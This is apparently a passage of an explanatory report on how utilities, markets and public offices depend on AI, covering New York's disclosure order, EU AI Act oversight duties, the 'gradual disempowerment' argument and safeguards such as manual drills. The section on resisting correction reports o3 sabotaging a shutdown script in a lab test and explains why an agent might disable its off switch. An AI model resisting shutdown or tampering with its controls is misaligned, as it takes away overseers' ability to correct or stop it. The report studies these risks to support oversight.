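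New York's utility regulator has begun to examine how much utilities depend on AI. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and disclose their rules for using it, Utility Dive reports. The commission warned that these systems are vulnerable to false outputs, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Utilities will also have to report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The order opened an inquiry and didn't find that any particular utility was too dependent on AI, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*.

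*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions AI used for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, where a failure would rarely cause a blackout by itself. But a utility can come to depend on software that only gives advice. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to look for equipment problems before they affect customers. If a utility cut its ordinary inspections because the software seemed reliable, it might not notice when the software started to miss faults. A list of AI systems won't reveal this dependence unless it also states how long the utility could manage without each one.

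### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
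- stop the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

The last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. A warehouse robot is usually safe when it stands still, but a safe state for a grid or a benefits office has to include another way of doing the work.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law puts too much of the burden on providers and neglects design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. A warning on the screen makes a clerk aware of the bias but doesn't give the clerk more time. The duty to raise awareness is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can more easily check whether the warning appeared than whether anyone took it seriously.

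The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the electricity supply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and decisions about who is eligible for public benefits, according to INNOQ's *Annex III*. It also includes credit scoring, but not trading. Controls on trading algorithms, including kill switches, come from separate market rules.

Much of the AI in a grid control room may fall outside the duty too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, excludes tools used only for optimisation, convenience or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, places demand forecasts, advisory assistants and outage warnings outside the high-risk class. It also places a forecast of grid imbalances outside that class, although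 it states that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

Some of the examples in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are hard to reconcile. A tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but one that detects them for an operator to check is not. Yet the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The Commission published the draft in May, and the final version may settle this.

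The oversight duty hasn't yet taken effect. It was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs a system in December 2026 could use it for more than three and a half years before the duty applies. A private utility's existing system could remain exempt indefinitely if its design doesn't change significantly.

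### Gradual disempowerment

The problems so far concern one organisation at a time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that similar pressures could cost humanity its influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system trying to take power. The argument has six premises:

1. These large systems broadly serve people's interests today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
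2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they don't set out to use it.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a company that gains economic power can use it to change the law in its favour.
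6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens.

Competition pushes companies to remove human approval. Suppose two freight brokers quote for the same jobs. One has an employee approve every quote within ten minutes, and the other uses an AI agent that answers in seconds. If customers take the first acceptable offer, the slower broker loses business even if its quotes contain fewer mistakes, and it has to either drop the approvals or shrink. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies stop training people for work they expect to automate, which leaves them with less choice about automating it later.

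The evidence from grids, markets and government supports some premises better than others. Robodebt illustrates the second and third. Staff used to check discrepancies, and removing that work also removed many chances to notice that a debt made no sense. The simulated trading programs that learned to collude fit the fourth, since they profited in ways that made prices less accurate for everyone else. The fifth is plausible, but these sectors offer little direct evidence for it. The sixth goes much further, from weaker influence in several places to a permanent loss of influence everywhere, and no existing case comes close to testing it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen these systems work without depending on people.

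In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening, interpret it, organise and fight back, and these reactions can slow or reverse a trend. Recent history gives this some support. Dutch judges struck down the law behind SyRI, Australia ended Robodebt, and American regulators tightened circuit breakers after the flash crash.

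These corrections show that resistance works today, but not that it would still work later, because they came from judges, voters, journalists and officials, whose influence Kulveit and colleagues expect to shrink. They also expect companies that gain from automation to use their wealth to influence the politicians and the public who might oppose it. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring either, because it includes serious social conflict that could begin before the most advanced AI arrives.

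Another objection is that AI could strengthen people's influence if each system faithfully served its user. For instance, a claimant's assistant could find the error in a benefits decision. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. The fast freight agent puts pressure on the careful broker by doing exactly what its owner wants.

### When a system resists correction

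*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many systems. This differs from a single program that acts to prevent people from changing it or switching it off, for example by disabling its off switch. When control is lost gradually, the off switch still works, but using it would do the organisation too much harm.

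A program does not have to fear death to disable its off switch. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a job, and there is a 10% chance that an operator will stop it first. Its expected score is 90 points. If it can disable the switch and loses no points for doing so, its expected score rises to 100. Training that rewards only finished jobs could therefore favour disabling the switch.

AI models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that a shutdown would follow. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial and newer models have replaced o3, so the rate is weak evidence of how current products behave.

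There is no public evidence that a system running a grid, a supply chain, a trading desk or a benefits office has resisted its operators in this way. Knight Capital's router kept trading because of a coding error, and it took no action to keep itself running. Most optimisers and learned policies in these sectors can't interfere with their own controls because they output only numbers, such as an order quantity or a power level. Language-model agents can sometimes edit files and change settings, so their developers need to keep the off switch and the activity log outside the agent's reach.

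There is much more evidence for habit and competition. The Polish clerks could override the program but rarely did. British air-traffic staff could enter flight plans by hand, but at less than a tenth of the normal speed.

### Keeping the ability to take over

Where people are too slow to intervene, hard limits on what a system can do are the most practical protection, because software can enforce them on every action. They can also be strictest where mistakes do the most harm. For example, a benefits office could let a program approve claims but never refuse them, since a wrongful refusal may leave a family without food. But a limit can block the right action in an emergency, and competition pressures firms to loosen it. A regulator can reduce that pressure by setting the same limit for every firm.

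Practising manual operation keeps staff skilled and preserves a working alternative to the automated system. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within hours. Utilities without enough trained staff would have taken longer. The cost of practice may be small. If a grid spends $10 million a day on generation and manual dispatch costs 1% more, each monthly eight-hour drill would cost about $33,000. People can't replace software that has to act within seconds, so the drills should cover only tasks that a person could take over.

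Independent data help people notice that they need to intervene. A second sensor from another manufacturer is better than a second copy of the same software, which may fail in the same way, as Britain's flight-planning backup did. But FirstEnergy's operators discounted independent reports they received by phone, so staff also need a rule for what to do when two sources disagree. Managers can test reviewers by adding cases with known errors to the queue, as airport security services do with fake images of weapons. If reviewers catch 5 of 20 planted errors, managers shouldn't count on them to catch most of the real ones.

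A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad update, and a comparison group shows whether the system is an improvement. After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike promised to release its updates in stages. But small trials can miss problems that arise only when many systems act together. In the earlier charging example, 10,000 cars added 70 MW of demand at midnight, but a trial with 100 of them would have added only 0.7 MW, too little for anyone to notice a problem.

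Expiry dates suit the timescale of a public office. Permission to use a system would end after, say, two years unless the office showed that the system still worked. This check would be useful because models like Togo's lose precision as they age. Renewal can easily become a formality, especially if the office has dismissed the staff who used to do the work and so can't let the permission lapse. To prevent this, the renewal application could include the result of the latest manual drill and the number of employees who can still decide a case without the software.
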